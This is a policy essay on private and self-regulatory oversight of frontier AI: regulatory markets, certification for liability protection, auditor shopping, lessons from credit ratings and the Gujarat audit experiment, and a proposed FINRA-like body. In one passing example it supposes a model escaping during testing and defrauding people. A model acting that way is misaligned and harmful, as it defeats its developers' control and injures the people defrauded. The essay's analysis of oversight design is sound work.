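A government that lacks the staff to examine AI models can let private organisations do it. These organisations can pay engineers more than a ministry can, and several can do the same job, so nobody has to depend on a single agency. But they need income, and the obvious source is the developers they examine.

### Licensed regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed an industry of private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was also working with OpenAI at the time, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that legislators and officials know too little to turn public demands into technical requirements, while the standards bodies that know enough are not accountable to voters.

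In their model, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators whose methods can achieve that result. Every company the law covers must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can switch to another. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and, if the government has authorised it, collects fines. Officials check the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

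In the journal version, Hadfield and Clark (2026) apply the approach to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks an AI model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests give high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The group would refine this standard as it learned more.

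The proposal deals with two of the failures that Wolf and Hayek described. Officials don't have to know the best method, because several companies look for it. Officials can also compare the companies' results, which is impossible when a single agency is in charge. The proposal also leaves political choices to elected governments. Hadfield and Clark complain that an international standards body has published statistical measures of bias in AI, although what counts as discrimination is a legal and moral question.

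Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost but not on quality, since each must achieve the result the government sets to keep its licence. This works if officials can measure the result. They can measure road safety by counting car accidents, but they have no such data for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and a bad one lets it rise to 2%. The good one has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster and the bad one has an 82% chance, so officials could hardly tell them apart by a clean record.

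Officials could measure something else, such as how a model performs in a test. According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These rates are easy to check, but the standard has developers assemble the question banks themselves, so a developer could choose questions that its model handles well.

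Hadfield and Clark don't expect private regulators to replace public ones. Officials might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but they would still need money and technical staff of their own. If only two or three companies develop a certain type of AI, there may be too little business to support competing regulators. The model also can't help a government that doesn't want to regulate.

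### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies that write safety and security standards and audit each member developer once a year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that its users cause by misusing its models, but it would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if one escaped during testing and defrauded people.

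Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose owners do not compensate the victims of fraudulent calls. He also thinks lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate victims, because only about half of the money reaches them, compared with an estimated 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. But his proposal does not include a compensation scheme, so someone harmed by a certified developer's model might receive nothing.

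A private body that imposed pointless costs would lose its members, because companies can leave. This addresses Ball's worry that a central regulator would slow AI in every field. The commission would have no broad power to make rules, and it would judge applicants only on their technical ability, which limits political interference.

However, developers have the least incentive to join when it comes to the largest risks. In an earlier example, a developer expected to pay only $1bn for a $50bn disaster, because it could lose no more than its $5bn in assets and victims had a one in five chance of winning. If the chance of such a disaster through misuse is 1% a year, legal protection against it is worth $10m a year to the developer. The developer would not adopt a $50m safeguard to get that protection, even if the safeguard halved society's expected losses of $500m a year. It might still join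 to avoid thousands of smaller claims, in which case the private body could require the safeguard in return.

Ball suggests ways to limit the protection. It could stop applying above a certain level of harm, such as $500m, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. The second version fits Shavell's argument better, since a developer that could still lose a lawsuit has a reason to do more than the standard requires.

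### How choosing an auditor weakens the audit

Both proposals let developers choose their own auditors. An auditor that fails a model may lose the developer's business to an auditor that would have passed it, so auditors may compete by being lenient.

Choice can weaken audits even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If a developer can consult five of them, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only the best report, the chance that at least one passes the model is

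1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A rule that developers must disclose every audit they commission would remove this advantage, but it would not make auditors less afraid of losing clients.

That fear would be strong at the frontier. If five developers each spent $10m a year on audits and five auditors split the work evenly, each auditor would have one client. An auditor that failed its client's model could go out of business.

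### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970 they charged investors for their ratings, and then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. American regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, such as those on how much capital a bank needed, so issuers had to have them.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities backed by risky mortgages. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. These downgrades alone don't prove that the agencies were lenient, because many investors without the agencies' conflict of interest also failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

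The rating agency Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 bonds from the 1970s in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, the difference disappeared. S&P had raised its ratings mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

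More competition among credit rating agencies did not solve the problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share in an industry, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. This is a serious warning for regulatory markets, where competition is supposed to improve the service. Hadfield and Clark reply that the agencies had no formal government oversight and that the law shielded them from liability for their mistakes, whereas the private regulators they propose could lose their licences.

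In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers of complex securities. The final law only required the SEC, the US securities regulator, to study the idea, and the SEC never put it into effect. The agencies had opposed the change, so their influence may have protected the conflict of interest as well as their fees.

### The Gujarat experiment

A two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the company being audited no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on the trial and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They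 randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The factory paid a fee it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Checks | No systematic checks | A second team repeated a random 20% of readings |
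| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that those readings were false.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. In 2015 the state adopted random assignment more widely.

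The Gujarat experiment changed payment, assignment and checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates and instruments to measure them, and a second team could return to the same chimney. A second team could repeat a test on an AI model, but the two teams might disagree because they had asked the model different questions. An AI agency would have to require auditors to record the exact model version, settings and prompts before it could tell a dishonest report from one that used a different method.

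The small number of developers is another obstacle. In Gujarat, an auditor who lost one factory as a client could still work for others, but an auditor who loses an AI developer has few other clients to turn to. There are also only a few organisations that can test a frontier model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and some of their staff used to work for the developers. Assigning auditors at random would do little to ensure independence if, for example, there were only four to choose from and two had conflicts of interest.

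### A FINRA for AI

An industry can have a single self-regulatory organisation instead of several competing auditors. The industry funds or runs this organisation, which writes and enforces the industry's rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American brokerage firms. It is a private non-profit body, but nearly every firm that deals with the public must belong to it. FINRA examines its members and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals.

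On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that its board include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and that most of its funding come from industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

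The body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Benchmarks measure ability more directly than a compute threshold does, but a developer could deliberately lower a model's scores to avoid the rules. Models below the frontier would be exempt, so the body would not burden most start-ups. At first it would write its tests in consultation with the developers, and later it would build its own secret tests.

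Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. A developer that fears its rivals may want to slow down only if they do too, and an industry body could arrange that. But a cartel might also want competitors to agree to develop their products more slowly, so a public official with no stake in the developers' profits would have to decide whether the danger justified the agreement.

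The government had already been working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan was meant to satisfy banks that feared cyberattacks and AI companies that disliked the improvised restrictions of June. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's recommendations.

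They may have supported the proposal because they preferred any predictable process to sudden export controls, so their support doesn't show that the body would be weak. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that Dario Amodei favoured a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day. Hassabis's voluntary stage would give developers time to influence the tests before anyone could enforce them.

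Hassabis wanted the body to be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But in August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation had stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta may have opposed the plan. A senior White House official cited in TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* said that Zuckerberg had opposed it in a call with President Trump. Another source told *Politico* that Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to change his mind, but had said that any appointees should share the president's light-touch approach.

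If the second account is right, the call illustrates how a company that can't stop a new regulator may still gain a great deal by quietly influencing who runs it.

### Does industry self-regulation work?

How well self-regulation works depends heavily on whether anyone can punish members that misbehave. In the late 1980s American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks or effective penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the programme's members did not reduce their toxic emissions any faster than other companies.

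Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and compares their performance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited the institute with substantial improvements in safety. The companies expected another serious accident to threaten all their plants, and a public regulator that could close plants backed the institute. AI developers have a weaker common interest, because one company's accident might send its customers to a rival instead of closing the industry.

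FINRA's record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who misbehaved lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. The study was possible because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories. Its figures don't show whether self-regulation works better than a government agency would, since nobody knows how much misconduct there would have been under one.

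Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, the Forum lacks the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that distinguish a supervised self-regulatory organisation from voluntary self-regulation. Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that these features matter more than the organisation's name or how many developers belong to it.

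### Critics of the FINRA model

In *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts that such bodies could play a narrow role but argues that they can't replace public oversight. He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this concern because a federal agency would supervise the body, but how much it helps depends on what the agency can overrule.

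In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are also concerned about industry funding, which they compare to credit ratings that issuers pay for. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by having more public than industry governors on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because public governors' interests can change. A retired bank executive, for example, might count as a public governor but still share the industry's outlook.

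One proposal would split the work of evaluating AI models into three parts with separate budgets. Only neutral funders would pay for the standards that define a safe model, industry would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to commit both money and access to their models, including those used only internally, for several years, so that a company couldn't withdraw either because it disliked a result.

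This would make it harder for developers to influence the standard, but it would require finding a neutral source of money. If Congress supplied the money each year, legislators could cut the budget after a decision that upset a powerful company. A charitable foundation might have its own views about AI, or investments in it.

A FINRA for AI also faces constitutional objections. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, argues that FINRA enforces federal law even though its leaders were not appointed as the Constitution requires. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Under a similar rule, an AI body might have to wait for a government agency before stopping a dangerous release.

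According to a Cato Institute commentary, people use "AI FINRA" to describe bodies with many different jobs, from accrediting auditors to investigating companies and judging disputes. Courts may allow a private body to do some of these jobs but not others. A body that only tested models and reported to an agency would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that could itself forbid a model's release.

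The supervising agency also needs to understand the work. According to another Lawfare article, the supervisor would approve the body's rules and budget, confirm its board, hear appeals and punish the body if necessary. The SEC has more experience with this kind of supervision than any other agency, but it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The Commerce Department has more of the expertise, but it also has an interest in promoting American AI.

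### Verification in bills and state laws

Ball's idea of legal protection for certified developers reached the California legislature in 2025, when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification was voluntary in the bill as introduced, so a careless company could decline it and risk lawsuits without that defence.

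Illinois has chosen to require audits, even for developers that would rather not have one. But a requirement creates customers for auditors whether or not the audits are any good, as bank capital rules did for rating agencies. Under Gujarat's old system, factories were legally required to obtain audits, yet most of the violations went unreported.

A private verifier's powers also matter. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described a draft federal bill that would let developers ignore verifiers' recommendations. An aide to Representative Lori Trahan said the final version would require developers to do whatever the verifier thought necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. That would make verification much more effective, but it would also give a private organisation the discretion that people fear in a licensing agency, and give developers more reason to look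 for a lenient verifier.

### Who pays, assigns, checks and revokes

The evidence from bonds and factories suggests four questions to ask about any scheme for private oversight. The main proposals answer them differently.

| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Developers pay their regulator | Not settled | Mostly industry |
| Who assigns the examiner? | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | One body examines all |
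| Who checks the examiner? | The licensing government | A government commission | A federal supervisor |
| Who can revoke its authority? | The licensing government | The commission | Not settled |

Developers can fund audits without controlling the money. A law could require each frontier developer to pay a fixed share of its revenue into a fund that pays auditors at a set rate. The rate has to cover a thorough audit, or auditors will save money by skipping tests. Setting the charge for several years at a time would protect the fund from retaliation by developers or legislators.

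The agency that runs the fund could assign auditors by lottery from a list of qualified organisations, excluding any with a financial tie to the developer. As with the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators, regular rotation would help keep auditors independent. An overlap between the old team and the new one would preserve some knowledge and let each see the other's mistakes.

If a single body like the one Hassabis proposes reviewed every model, developers could not shop for a lenient auditor. But if that body became lenient, every model would get a lenient review, and there would be no rival auditor's results to compare with the body's own. Separate teams could provide that comparison by repeating some of its tests.

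Repeated tests, like the back-checks in Gujarat, also deter dishonesty. An auditor has no financial reason to be lenient when

q × d × r × L > G

where q is the chance that somebody repeats the audit, d is the chance that the second audit exposes the leniency, r is the chance that the government then revokes the licence, L is what the licence is worth and G is what the auditor gains from being lenient. Suppose the licence is worth $50m, leniency brings $4m of extra business, the government repeats 20% of audits, and a repeat exposes leniency 60% of the time. If revocation is certain, the auditor expects to lose $6m by being lenient and does better to be honest. If the government revokes only half of the time, the expected loss is $3m and leniency pays.

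Governments may well hesitate to punish an auditor when few others could replace it. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit the biggest companies. When prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled the case in 2005 without a conviction, partly because many people feared that a conviction would leave only three. An AI agency with four qualified auditors would face the same problem.

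Ball would make revocation more severe. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency. But if one body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits, and the commission would be under great pressure not to do so. The threat could therefore fail through time inconsistency, because it would be sensible to make but would do great harm if carried out.

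Smaller penalties would be more credible. The agency could stop assigning new work to an auditor for six months, make it repay its fee or bar the people responsible, while letting it continue its other audits. If developers paid into a common fund, another auditor could take over without negotiating a new contract.

The agency could still ignore what the repeated tests found, perhaps because it wanted the military to have a model quickly. Routine random audits of the agency's decisions would reveal this if Congress's audit office published how often the second audit disagreed with the first and what the agency did about it.
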